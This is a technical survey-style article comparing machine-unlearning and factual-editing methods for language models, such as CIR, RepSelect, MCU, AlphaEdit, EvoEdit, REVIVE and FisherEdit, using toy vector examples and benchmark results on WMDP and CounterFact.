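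The filtered update also moves the target's output by only 1 unit instead of 10, so the same amount of unlearning needs a step size ten times as large. Because the filtered update is shorter, the weights move only about 3.2 times as far as they would without the filter. CIR makes part of this adjustment automatically, because Sondej and Yang rescale every update to a fixed length.

The filter protects the capital of Spain, but the larger step can harm other facts about France. For example, a third fact, the currency of France, might have the activation (0, 1, 0), which uses the France coordinate but not the one for capitals. Without the filter, the update moves this fact's output by 1 unit, a tenth as far as the target's. With the filter, the update moves both outputs equally far.

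A real model may have further directions specific to the combination of "France" and "capital", which would make the problem smaller. In Sondej and Yang's overlap measurements, a sentence saying that Napoleon was French overlapped about 10% with the Paris update before filtering. Repeating that measurement on filtered updates would show whether the overlap rises.

The filter can also remove the target if the forget set is very small. With only the France and Spain facts, removing the direction of the mean leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) for France. This vector lies entirely along the only principal component, so removing that component too leaves nothing to unlearn with. Sondej and Yang had hundreds of sentences and removed a few dozen directions, so they were probably far from this limit, but someone unlearning a handful of facts might not be.

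The wording of the forget set also matters, because every token adds its own product to the update. Sondej and Yang had a language model write short sentences that state only the target fact, and they report that leaving out padding greatly reduced disruption. For example, a sentence would be "The capital of France is Paris", without a remark about the city's importance to tourism. They used three sentences per fact. Using more made unlearning worse, probably because the later sentences were lower quality.

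### The MLP-breaking loss

CIR works with any unlearning loss. Sondej and Yang first tried losses that act on the model's final predictions. The best of these directly lowered the scores of the answer's tokens, stopping at zero. It strongly suppressed the model's ability to produce the answer, but the model could still recognise the answer in a multiple-choice list. Losses that act on the model's internal vectors removed both abilities.

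Circuit Breakers, an earlier method of this second kind, lowers the cosine between each token's residual-stream vector and the original model's vector at the same position to zero. But the cosine can fall without the model losing anything. If the original vector is (3, 1, 0) and training adds (0, 0, 30), the cosine drops from 1 to about 0.1, although the original vector is still there. Sondej and Yang observed that training on the cosine tends to make activations longer, and that it disrupts the model much more than training on the dot product does for the same amount of unlearning.

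Their MLP-breaking loss therefore uses the dot product. It also compares the outputs of the MLPs before they join the residual stream:

loss = max(0, h · hₒ) / n²

Here h is the MLP's current output at a token, hₒ is the original model's output there, and n is the average norm of the original outputs. Dividing by n² stops later layers, whose outputs have larger norms, from dominating the loss.

The derivative of this loss with respect to h is hₒ/n² as long as the dot product is positive. Each step reduces the output's component along its original direction until the two are at right angles. Whatever the original outputs have in common across tokens will also appear in the output gradients, so the gradient side of the filter has a lot to remove.

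The search over layers described earlier also shows how much the filter and the loss each contribute. With layers 6 to 12, no retain-set training and the same limit on disruption, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after relearning was 57.2% with the Circuit Breakers loss alone, 43.7% with the CIR filter added, and 37.4% with CIR and the MLP-breaking loss. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the filter.

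The loss doesn't depend on anything after layer 12, so each run can skip the rest of the 32-layer network. Unlearning 112 biology facts took 251 seconds on one GPU, or about 2.2 seconds per fact.

The full method still includes retain-set training, which penalises changes to the residual stream on retain text. Without this training, accuracy after relearning was 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity, which Sondej and Yang describe as worse than the results with it. Both runs kept the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, within 0.1% of its original value. The filter doesn't replace retain-set training, at least with this loss.

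### RepSelect's soft collapse

RepSelect changes each weight matrix once. Sondej and colleagues keep the temporary LoRA adapter switched on while they sum the gradient-ascent gradients over the forget set into a matrix G, without applying them. They then discard the adapter, compute the SVD of G, shrink its top 512 directions, and subtract a multiple of the result from the original weights.

The adapter makes the unwanted text more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the loss on the forget text from 3.42 to 2.64 for hazardous biology and from 2.05 to 1.33 for flattery. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely, so without the adapter it would push hard even where the model isn't showing the behaviour.

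RepSelect shrinks each component according to its strength instead of removing it. Let λ₁ to λₖ be the top k singular values, from largest to smallest, and let v₁ to vₖ be their input directions. The filter replaces each activation a by

a − Σᵢ (1 − λₖ/λᵢ) (a · vᵢ) vᵢ.

This multiplies the component of a along vᵢ by λₖ/λᵢ. If λᵢ is ten times λₖ, the smallest of the top k, the component shrinks to a tenth of its size. The component along vₖ and everything outside the top k stay the same. The version that Sondej and colleagues now recommend squares the singular values, which would shrink the same component to a hundredth of its size.

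Suppose the singular value is 10 for the first coordinate in the capitals example and 1 for the weakest of the k directions. The table shows how far each version of the update moves the three facts' outputs. The last column gives the step size needed to move the target by the original 10 units.

| Filter | Filtered activation | Capital of France (target) | Capital of Spain | Currency of France | Step size |
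|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 0) | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1× |
| Soft, linear | (0.3, 1, 0) | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 5.3× |
| Soft, squared | (0.03, 1, 0) | 1.09 | 0.09 | 1 | 9.2× |
| Hard | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10× |

The spillover onto Spain is 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 with the linear version and 0.09/1.09 = 0.08 with the squared version, which is almost as low as with hard removal. The spillover onto the currency of France rises instead, from 0.1 without a filter to 0.53 with the linear version, 0.92 with the squared version and 1 with hard removal.

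RepSelect applies the same formula to the output gradients, using the output directions of the SVD. The change in another fact's loss is a product of an activation factor and a gradient factor, so the two effects multiply. Suppose the target has the output gradient (1, 1, 0) and the Spanish fact has (1, 0, 1), with the first coordinate again ten times as strong. Without a filter, the gradient factor for Spain is half that for France. Linear shrinking changes the target's gradient to (0.1, 1, 0) and lowers that ratio to 0.1/1.1 = 0.09. Multiplying by the 0.47 from the activation side reduces the effect on Spain's loss to about 4% of the effect on France's, compared with 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% without filtering.

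RepSelect can sum the products of the tokens' vectors first, then filter the rows and columns of the resulting matrix. This gives the same result as filtering each token's vectors before multiplying and summing them, because every token goes through the same linear filter.

A second shortcut is possible because there is only one update, which Sondej and colleagues can store and apply at different strengths until they reach a given level of disruption. A complete run, including the relearning test, took 3 to 20 minutes, compared with about 5 hours to tune a typical baseline.

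They chose a single pass after runs of one or two passes kept doing best in their early searches. Longer runs removed more at first but were less robust to relearning. A version with several passes was unstable with gradient ascent, and switching to the NPO loss made it stable but no better than the single pass.

### Which parts of the filter matter

Sondej and colleagues tested variants of the filter on 15 combinations of three models and five datasets. They switched the adapter off and, for each variant, searched for the strength that produced the same disruption, a KL divergence of 0.01 on held-out WikiText passages. They then measured how likely the unwanted answers were after relearning. If disruption weren't held equal, a filter could look good just by weakening the edit.

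Without a filter, the update is plain gradient ascent, which failed to unlearn within the budget. Almost every version of the filter did better. The exception, which used retain-set directions to filter only the output gradients, barely helped.

Filtering both sides generally beat filtering one. When the directions come from the forget set, though, filtering both sides just shrinks the same components more strongly, as Sondej and colleagues point out in an appendix, so the result doesn't show that the two sides contribute different information. The matrix G is a sum of outer products of its own singular directions, so shrinking vᵢ on the input side and shrinking the matching output direction both reduce the same singular value. If that value is 10 and the weakest is 1, the linear filter lowers it to 1 when applied to either side alone and to 0.1 when applied to both. The squared filter applied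 to one side also lowers it to 0.1.

Linear filtering on both sides changes each singular value λᵢ among the top k to λₖ²/λᵢ. This reverses their order, so the direction with the largest singular value in the original gradient ends up with the smallest of the k.

Directions from the retain set provide a real test of filtering activations versus gradients, because the forget gradient does not align with them. With squared shrinking, filtering both beat filtering either alone in 14 of the 15 combinations. Filtering only the activations helped, while filtering only the gradients had very little effect. The activations therefore seem to account for most of the benefit, with the gradients adding some more. This fits the earlier finding by Baser and colleagues that overlap in activations is a better predictor of how far a bystander fact shifts than overlap in whole gradients.

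Raising k makes the filter shrink more directions and also shrink the top ones harder, because it multiplies each of the top k directions by the k-th singular value divided by that direction's own. With singular values of 10, 5 and 1, k = 2 multiplies the three directions by 0.5, 1 and 1, while k = 3 multiplies them by 0.1, 0.2 and 1. RepSelect's improvement up to 128 directions could therefore come from either effect, and the test doesn't separate them.

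The RepSelect paper doesn't use CIR as a baseline, and none of the variants removes its directions completely, so it remains unclear whether soft shrinking is better than hard removal when everything else is the same.

### The version now recommended

The main RepSelect results use forget-set directions and linear shrinking. Sondej and colleagues now recommend retain-set directions with squared singular values, because later ablations favoured that pair. The largest gain they mention is for facts about famous people in Qwen3.5-9B, where the probability of the right answer after relearning was 23.8% with retain-set directions and 37.5% with forget-set directions, using squared shrinking on both sides in each case. Across all 15 combinations, the recommended version was the best or close to it.

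The paper also gives a theoretical reason. To unlearn as much as possible for a given amount of change on retain text, the update's component in each direction should be divided by that direction's variance on the text. The squared singular values of the retain gradient approximate these variances, while the linear version divides by something closer to a standard deviation. The paper describes the filter as damping components in inverse proportion to their variance, which fits the recommended version better than the one in the main results.

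The capitals example suggests why the right strength of shrinking depends on the choice of text. Strong shrinking nearly eliminates the top directions, which is risky when they come from the forget set because they may carry the content to be removed. When they come from the retain set, strong shrinking applies to the directions that the retain text uses. A retain set that mentions the currency of France and other French facts would also give the France coordinate a large singular value, so the filter would shrink that coordinate too and protect those facts. Unlearning would then have to rely on what is specific to the combination of France and its capital.

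The evidence for the new version is good but has some gaps. The ablations ran without the adapter, which matters for flattery, animal abuse and famous people. They also used the same datasets to choose and evaluate the variant, though selection alone is unlikely to explain an advantage that appears in all three models on three of the datasets. Sondej and colleagues compared the older version, but not the new one, with GradDiff, NPO and the other baselines.

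The new version needs one more pass, over retain text, to compute its directions. The older version doesn't train on retain text, unlike CIR and most of the baselines, and protects general text using only information from the forget set.

### Projecting inside the loss

MCU leaves the weight update alone and changes what the loss can see. Xiao and colleagues write P(h) for an internal vector h without the parts along the mean and the top principal components. For RMU, the loss at each token changes from ‖h − c u‖² to

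‖P(h) − c u‖²,

where u is a random direction and c sets the length of the target. For MLP Breaking, they apply P to both the current and the original output before taking the dot product.

If P is an exact projection, the derivative of the new RMU loss with respect to h is 2(P(h) − c P(u)). This has no component along the removed directions, so MCU filters them out of the output gradient at the point where the loss is applied. The paper's formula leaves the target u unfiltered, so the loss is more selective than claimed in the paper.

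But it doesn't change the activations, so the update to the matrix that produces h is still g aᵀ with the full activation a. In the capitals example, a is still (3, 1, 0), and the update still moves the output for Spain 0.9 times as far as the output for France. Only the direction in which both outputs move has changed. To reach earlier matrices, the gradient passes back through other weights, which can turn it towards shared directions again. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the parameter update need not stay within the intended subspace.

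The experiments test MCU and CIR separately and together on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives MMLU accuracy, with the rise in WikiText loss in brackets. The original model scored 65.1%. Years is a set of questions about the dates of 20th-century events.

| Method | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8 (20.7%) | 45.5 (30.0%) | 56.8 (20.4%) |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 (20.2%) | 46.5 (20.5%) | 52.0 (19.3%) |
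| RMU + CIR | 64.1 (0.6%) | 63.7 (1.0%) | 57.1 (10.2%) |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 (0.6%) | 63.5 (1.0%) | 57.2 (10.1%) |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 (13.2%) | 58.7 (36.4%) | 60.8 (23.9%) |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4 (10.5%) | 60.3 (35.7%) | 61.5 (21.4%) |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 (0.1%) | 64.8 (0.1%) | 64.6 (1.0%) |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 (0.1%) | 64.5 (0.1%) | 63.8 (1.0%) |

MCU on its own doesn't protect general ability. It lowered MMLU in three of the six comparisons with the plain loss and raised it in the other three, with changes between −4.8 and +1.6 points. CIR raised MMLU in all six, by up to 18.2 points. One would expect this if most of the damage passes through the activations, which CIR filters and MCU doesn't.

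The result also supports CIR more strongly than the CIR paper's own tests could, because it comes from another team and includes a loss that CIR wasn't designed around. However, the two teams used much of the same set-up, including the WMDP question subsets.

Xiao and colleagues stopped each method at a different limit on WikiText loss, chosen so that accuracy on the forget questions came close to the 25% expected from guessing while MMLU stayed reasonable. The WikiText figures therefore show roughly how much damage each method did to reach that point, not how the methods compare under a shared limit. The comparison is still fair on WMDP-Cyber, where RMU with CIR did far less damage than RMU alone or RMU with MCU at nearly equal accuracy on the forget questions (28.0%, 28.7% and 28.8%, respectively).

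These results may somewhat exaggerate CIR's advantage for RMU. RMU lowered MMLU by 8 to 20 points here, but by only about one point on Zephyr-7B in the tests by Fang and colleagues, for a similar amount of forgetting on WMDP. Models and settings differ, but RMU can evidently do better than it does in this table, which would leave less for CIR to improve. CIR also hardly helped RMU on Years, where it raised MMLU only from 56.8% to 57.1%, although it halved the increase in WikiText loss.

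Adding MCU to CIR left MMLU within a point of CIR alone on Llama. The differences were similarly small on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, apart from a 1.7-point gain on biology in Qwen. The benefit of adding MCU was that less of the removed content came back after relearning.

One reason may be the point at which the loss reaches zero. Suppose an MLP's original output is (3, 1, 0) and CIR prevents any change to the first coordinate. The original MLP-breaking loss reaches zero only when the whole dot product does, so the second coordinate would have to fall from 1 to −9 to cancel the 9 from the first. With MCU, the loss excludes the first coordinate and reaches zero when the second does. On WMDP-Cyber, accuracy on the forget questions right after unlearning was 20.2% with CIR alone, which is below chance, and 25.9% with MCU added. This suggests overshooting without MCU, but biology showed almost no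 difference and Years showed the reverse.

Adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR also makes unlearning take longer. Without MCU, it took 96 steps on cybersecurity and 154 on biology to bring accuracy on the forget questions down to about 23%. With MCU, it took 208 and 231 steps, at about the same WikiText loss.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the choice of directions MCU removes matters. With CIR in place, they removed the top components, a lower-ranked group of the same size, or random directions. On WMDP-Cyber, MMLU was 64.7%, 65.1% and 65.2%, respectively, and WikiText loss rose by 0.1% in each case. The choice affected how much knowledge returned after relearning but made no clear difference to general ability. However, CIR had already brought MMLU almost back to its original level, so this test left little room for a difference.

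## Keeping factual edits away from protected directions

Replacing a fact leaves less choice of directions than unlearning one, because the edit must produce a specific new answer rather than just make the old one less likely. If France moved its capital to Lyon, for example, the edited matrix would have to map a specific input, the key for France, to a specific output, the vector that makes the model answer "Lyon". Much of that key may lie in directions that other facts also use. If the update avoids those directions, it must produce the whole change in output through the rest of the key, which requires a larger change to the weights.

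*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes how ROME finds two vectors, a key and a value. To get the key, k, ROME runs the model on the fact and records the input to the last MLP matrix of a chosen layer at the last token of the subject. It then uses gradient descent to find a value, v, that makes the model give the new answer when v replaces the matrix's output at that token.

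This choice of token limits what any filter on the key can do. A token can't draw on later ones, so the key at "France" is the same in "France's capital is" and "France's currency is", and a change to the matrix shifts its output equally in both. Only the choice of value, v, can change one fact without changing the other. The search for v therefore also aims to keep the model's outputs unchanged on a sample of other prompts, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) explains. According to the original ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), a fact and its reversed form need separate edits, so teaching the model that Lyon is the capital of France would take a second edit with Lyon as the subject.

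### ROME and MEMIT

Once k and v are known, the editor needs a change Δ to the matrix W that makes it map k to v and has little effect on its other outputs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT solve two versions of this problem. Let the columns of K₀ be ordinary keys collected from general text, and let r = v − Wk be the change in output that the edit requires. ROME minimizes ‖ΔK₀‖², the total squared change in output on the ordinary keys, subject to Δk = r.

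The ordinary keys matter only through C = K₀K₀ᵀ, their covariance matrix without the mean subtracted. The method of Lagrange multipliers says that at the minimum ΔC = m kᵀ for some vector m. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives Δ = m (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, and the condition Δk = r then determines m:

Δ = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

This is an outer product, like a gradient step, but with C⁻¹k in place of the activation. Suppose C is diagonal with entries 100, 1 and 1, so that ordinary keys use the first coordinate far more than the others. Multiplying by C⁻¹ changes the key for the capital of France from (3, 1, 0) to (0.03, 1, 0). RepSelect's squared filter gave the same vector in the earlier example because it also divides each component by something like its variance.

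The spillover is also the same as with that filter, with 8% onto the capital of Spain and 92% onto the currency of France. The weight change is about 2.9 times as large as without C⁻¹. ROME therefore already keeps edits away from common directions, but this requires a larger weight change and causes more spillover along rare directions.

MEMIT stores many facts at once. Its keys are the columns of K₁ and the required changes in output are the columns of R. It doesn't insist on an exact fit, and instead minimises ‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖², which gives

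Δ = R K₁ᵀ (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

For a single fact this equals r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k), which differs from ROME's update only in size, not direction. With λ = 1, France's output would move 52% of the way to its target. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) estimates C from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, uses λ = 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for LLaMA, and spreads the edit over six neighbouring layers. The MEMIT paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), reports that the method handles about a hundred times as many edits as earlier approaches. MEMIT does much worse when the edits arrive in sequence, and the earlier drift measurements showed it collapsing after 2,000 edits.

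### AlphaEdit's projector

ROME and MEMIT make common directions expensive but still allow some change along them. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, rule them out:

1. Collect keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute C.
2. Let P project onto the eigenvectors of C with eigenvalues of 0.01 or less, which is the kind of projector that KUDA builds from retain text.
3. Find the best update of the form ΔP. It should store the new facts, stay small, and leave alone the outputs for facts edited earlier, whose keys are the columns of Kₚ.

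The last step minimises

‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²,

with λ = 1 in the published formula. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update

ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹.

With an exact null space, no preserved output would change, but the threshold makes the protection approximate, as in KUDA. The threshold is an absolute number, so which directions it protects depends on the scale of the keys and on whether the implementation sums or averages the 100,000 products.

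For a single edit, the formula becomes r (Pk)ᵀ / (λ + kᵀPk). The output for the target moves a fraction

kᵀPk / (λ + kᵀPk)

of the way to its new value, where kᵀPk is the squared length of the key that survives the projection. If P removes the first coordinate in the capitals example, Pk is (0, 1, 0). Spain's output then stays still, but with λ = 1 France's moves only halfway. A smaller λ would bring it closer.

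*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) uses the same quantity to measure how easily a fact can be edited, and adjusts the penalty for each key. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) likewise notes that projection weakens an edit whose key overlaps heavily with common keys.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on CounterFact, the benchmark of false facts that Zhang and colleagues used in their drift experiment. CounterFact has three main scores. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the edited prompt, and generalisation is the same for paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity is how often the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer on prompts about neighbouring facts. Each score compares only two answers, so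 random choices would score about 50% on all three.

After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy, 94.2% on generalisation and 67.9% on specificity. MEMIT scored 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%, not far from chance. AlphaEdit kept the model's scores on GLUE tasks and MMLU at their original level for 3,000 edits, while the other methods had lost most of that performance by 2,000.

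AlphaEdit differs from MEMIT in both its projector and its penalty (MEMIT's formula for a sequence of edits has C where AlphaEdit's has λI), so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the projector's effect. Another experiment comes closer by adding the projection to MEMIT and two related methods, PRUNE and RECT. This improved their editing scores by 28% on average and their general abilities by 43%.

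Specificity also fell much further than the guarantee would suggest, from 89.5% in the unedited model to 67.9%. Some of that drop may come from neighbouring facts whose keys weren't in the sample, but *BetaEdit* (2026) found that AlphaEdit also changed the outputs on the preserved keys themselves. These changes grew with each round of edits and were often larger than MEMIT's. *BetaEdit* attributes them to AlphaEdit's use of an approximate null space. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) makes the same point and adds that a finite sample of keys can only estimate the null space. AlphaEdit also drops MEMIT's explicit penalty on changes to preserved keys, so its objective doesn't limit the changes that the projector fails to remove.

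### Updating the projector during a sequence

AlphaEdit's projector never changes, so it doesn't protect facts that earlier edits changed. The term ‖ΔPKₚ‖² discourages further changes to those facts, but it grows as edits accumulate and conflicts with fitting the next batch. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the directions that earlier edits used from the projector.

After each batch, EvoEdit projects that batch's keys with the current P and takes an SVD of the result. It puts the output directions with singular values above a threshold into a matrix Q, then updates the projector:

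P_new = P − QQᵀ.

Later edits can no longer use these directions, so they leave the earlier edits intact, except for any parts that fall below the threshold. EvoEdit drops the penalty on past keys but keeps the penalty on update size. It also solves a small linear system with one row per fact in the batch, instead of inverting a matrix as wide as the key. For 500 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, this cut the time spent computing updates from 22 to 9 seconds.

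In the capitals example, the first projector leaves (0, 1, 0) for France, and EvoEdit removes that direction after the edit. Projecting Spain's key then leaves (0, 0, 1), so the editor can still change the capital of Spain without affecting France. But if France moves its capital again, its projected key is zero and the formula produces no update. In a real model, truncation may leave a small nonzero projected key, but then the new edit would have to be very large. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks don't control how closely the edits in a sequence are related, so the results are little evidence of how EvoEdit handles facts that change twice.

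The available space also shrinks as edits accumulate. The last MLP matrix in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 input coordinates, and each batch of 100 edits can use up to 100 directions, so 10,000 unrelated edits could use up to about 70% of the space. Overlap between keys and the threshold presumably make the real figure lower.

EvoEdit preserved earlier edits better than AlphaEdit in a test that applied edits one at a time. Lyu and colleagues tracked the first 100 facts in a sequence of 2,000. By the end, accuracy on the original prompts had fallen by 53% with AlphaEdit and 2% with EvoEdit. Accuracy on paraphrases had fallen by 34% with AlphaEdit and 7% with EvoEdit.

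EvoEdit's lead on the standard scores is small after 2,000 edits. On Llama-3-8B it scored 99.7% on efficacy, 94.9% on generalisation and 70.0% on specificity. The AlphaEdit scores listed for comparison exactly match those in the original AlphaEdit paper, so they probably don't come from a new run under the same conditions. MEMIT's row for Qwen2.5-7B is also identical to its Llama row, which looks like a copying error. The difference between the methods is much larger after 10,000 edits.

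### REVIVE's filter

REVIVE takes its protected directions from the matrix it edits instead of collecting keys. Zhang and colleagues based it on the tests described earlier, in which noise along the strongest singular directions of the weights did the most harm.

REVIVE accepts an update ΔW from any editing method. It computes the SVD of the weight matrix and finds the smallest number of components whose singular values make up 10% of the total. If the columns of U and V are the output and input directions of these components, the filtered update is

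(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ).

The filter removes every part of the update that responds to a protected input direction or writes to a protected output direction. AlphaEdit and EvoEdit filter only the input side.

According to the main text, these directions come from the original weights, but according to the implementation notes, REVIVE recomputes the SVD from the current weights before each update. The difference should be small at first because the filtered update doesn't change the protected components, so they remain singular components of the edited matrix. The set would change only if edits made another component strong enough to displace them. Zhang and colleagues found that the leading directions stayed aligned with the originals over a long sequence of MEMIT edits.

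Because REVIVE filters a finished update, the editing method can't compensate for what the filter removes. Suppose the protected input direction is the first coordinate in the capitals example. An update fitted with the unfiltered key (3, 1, 0) would keep 10% of its effect on the target, while one fitted with ROME's (0.03, 1, 0) would keep 92%, because C⁻¹ has already shrunk that coordinate. This may be one reason REVIVE works well with MEMIT, although strong directions of the weights may not match common directions of the keys.

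The table gives results for CounterFact on Llama-3-8B, in percentages, with batches of 100 throughout.

| Method | Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MEMIT + REVIVE | 10,000 | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 66.8 | 58.3 | 51.8 | Lyu and colleagues |
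| EvoEdit | 10,000 | 98.3 | 91.2 | 63.9 | Lyu and colleagues |
| MEMIT + REVIVE | 20,000 | 91.9 | 79.7 | 56.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit + REVIVE | 20,000 | 97.5 | 87.2 | 57.7 | Zhang and colleagues |

Zhang and colleagues also ran AlphaEdit for 10,000 edits and got 56.9% for generalisation and 52.3% for specificity, close to the figures from Lyu and colleagues. It is therefore reasonable to compare results across the two papers, and EvoEdit performs somewhat better than MEMIT with REVIVE.

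REVIVE preserves general abilities much better than neighbouring facts. After 10,000 edits, models with REVIVE kept 86% of their original performance on average across the GLUE tasks and MMLU, while MEMIT alone had fallen to nearly zero by 3,000 edits and AlphaEdit collapsed after 8,000. Specificity, which measures how well neighbouring facts are preserved, was 57–58% after 20,000 edits in these two runs, compared with about 90% before editing and 50% for guessing.

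### The challenge to the null-space account

In October 2026, Yang, Fu and colleagues argued in *FisherEdit* that AlphaEdit works mainly because of its penalty on update size, not its projector. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

They first found that the projector is nearly the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions had eigenvalues above the threshold. This doesn't prove much, because a few directions can contain most of a key. Suppose only the first of the 14,336 coordinates were shared, and France's key were (3, 1, 0) followed by zeros. A projector that removed the first coordinate would still be nearly the identity matrix, yet it would remove 90% of the key's squared length. Measuring the share of each key that remains after projection would be more informative.

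Switching the projector off is a better test. Yang and colleagues did this at a range of penalty strengths and report that the scores with and without it largely overlap. However, other results in the same paper suggest that the projector has some effect. One ablation of their own method, FisherEdit, weights all parameters uniformly instead of individually. That leaves a plain penalty of strength 0.001 and no projector, so it should be the same method as AlphaEdit at that strength with P switched off. The table collects the relevant rows.

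| Penalty | Projector | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, strength 1 (AlphaEdit) | Yes | 99.79 | 90.15 | 73.25 | 87.73 |
| Size, strength 0.001 | Yes | 99.90 | 90.77 | 74.95 | 88.54 |
| Size, strength 0.001 | No | 99.90 | 91.02 | 72.22 | 87.71 |
| Fisher-weighted (FisherEdit) | No | 99.90 | 90.92 | 75.68 | 88.83 |

At a strength of 0.001, specificity is 2.7 points higher with the projector, with almost no loss of generalisation. AlphaEdit's specificity had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three random seeds. A 2.7-point gap would be hard to see on a plot that also shows total collapse. The two rows come from different parts of the paper and may differ in implementation, so a direct rerun would be worthwhile. Still, "contributes little" seems to understate the projector's effect on specificity.

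The evidence that the penalty matters is stronger. At a strength of 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude during the sequence and the model collapsed. At 0.0001 they had large spikes, and from 0.001 upwards they stayed bounded. The projector was on throughout, so it can't prevent this runaway growth. Above that minimum, the exact strength made little difference. Between 0.001 and 1, the average score varied by 0.8 points on Llama and 1.6 on Qwen2.5-7B. (The paper says at most 0.81, which overlooks Qwen.)

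The penalty may also explain much of AlphaEdit's lead over MEMIT. Multiplying by C⁻¹ damps common directions but amplifies those that ordinary keys hardly use, by a factor of 10,000 where the eigenvalue is 0.0001. A plain penalty on size limits changes in those directions too. The practical effect depends on the weight that MEMIT gives to C.

Shared directions still have some protection when the projector is switched off, because the facts are edited in a batch. A hundred facts that need different new outputs can't all get them through a direction they share, so the solution has to rely on the differences between their keys. In the capitals example, if the batch contains 99 other capitals and the penalty is small, each edit moves a capital outside the batch only about 1% as far as it moves the capital it targets, though the effects of a hundred edits can add up. The term for past edits gives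 similar protection in later batches, and Yang and colleagues kept it in both versions.

Results with one edit at a time fit this explanation. AlphaEdit held its scores on general tasks for 3,000 edits in batches of 100, but Lyu and colleagues found that with single edits, its scores were falling on two of four such tasks within 2,000 edits. Editing one at a time also takes a hundred times as many updates for the same number of edits, which could do damage for other reasons. A cleaner test would remove the projector and the past-edit term together, at several batch sizes.

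### Edit success against specificity

If AlphaEdit's projector is too weak, one could lower the threshold so that it removes more directions. When Yang and colleagues tried this, specificity rose, but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply. They conclude that the removed directions also carry information the edit needs, as one would expect when a key lies largely in shared directions.

The penalty may cause part of the fall in edit success. Under the formula for a single edit with λ = 1, the output moves 91% of the way to its target if the surviving squared length of the key is 10, 50% if it is 1, and 9% if it is 0.1. If the penalty stayed at its default while the projector became stricter, the edits would have failed partly because a fixed penalty restricts an edit more when the key is shorter. Lowering λ as the projector became stricter would show how much success the editor could recover,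 though the weight changes would be larger.

REVIVE has the same trade-off. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B and 10,000 edits, increasing the protected share of the singular values from 5% to 30% raised specificity from 59.7% to 71.9%. However, generalisation to paraphrases fell from 86.0% to 67.6%, and efficacy on the edited prompts fell from 94.5% to 88.9%. Generalisation may have fallen more because directions common to many texts also help a new fact carry over from one wording to another.

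High specificity can also mean that an edit has failed. NSE, a method that edits only selected neurons, scored 86.1% on specificity after 10,000 edits but only 44.4% on generalisation. Averaging efficacy, generalisation and specificity penalises failed edits, but it weights all three equally, and efficacy is so close to 100% for the best methods that it hardly distinguishes them.

### A penalty for each weight

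FisherEdit has no projector and penalises changes to some weights more than others. For each weight, it computes the derivative of the loss on 1,000 questions from MMLU, then squares the derivatives and averages them. This gives Fᵢⱼ, the diagonal of what statisticians call the empirical Fisher information matrix. The penalty on the update is

λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²,

summed over all weights. For small changes, the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit is roughly half of this sum without the λ, provided the effects of different weights don't interact. The penalty therefore approximates disruption itself, whereas AlphaEdit's penalty treats all weights alike.

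For a single token, Fᵢⱼ is gᵢ²aⱼ², so it reflects both the output gradient and the activation, while the covariance C reflects only activations. But F treats each weight separately, so it can't represent a shared direction that mixes many coordinates. CrispEdit, covered in the next section, combines the input and output sides of the weight matrix with a projection onto chosen directions.

FisherEdit averages 88.83 on CounterFact, 1.10 points above AlphaEdit's 87.73. Most of that lead comes from the weaker penalty, since AlphaEdit reaches 88.54 with a penalty strength of 0.001, which narrows the gap to 0.29 points. The gap after tuning is larger on the other two models, at 1.89 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.98 on Olmo-3-7B, and is mostly in generalisation.

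It is also unclear what the Fisher weighting improves. In the single run on Llama, FisherEdit led AlphaEdit mainly on specificity, as expected if it protects sensitive weights. Over three reshuffled runs, specificity was nearly equal (73.9% and 73.8%), and FisherEdit led on generalisation instead (92.7% and 90.2%). Replacing F with a uniform penalty lowered specificity by 3.5 points, so the weighting is better than protecting only the batch and past edits. Its advantage over AlphaEdit's projector is small on Llama, but it takes 18 minutes to prepare, compared with nearly 11 hours for the projector.

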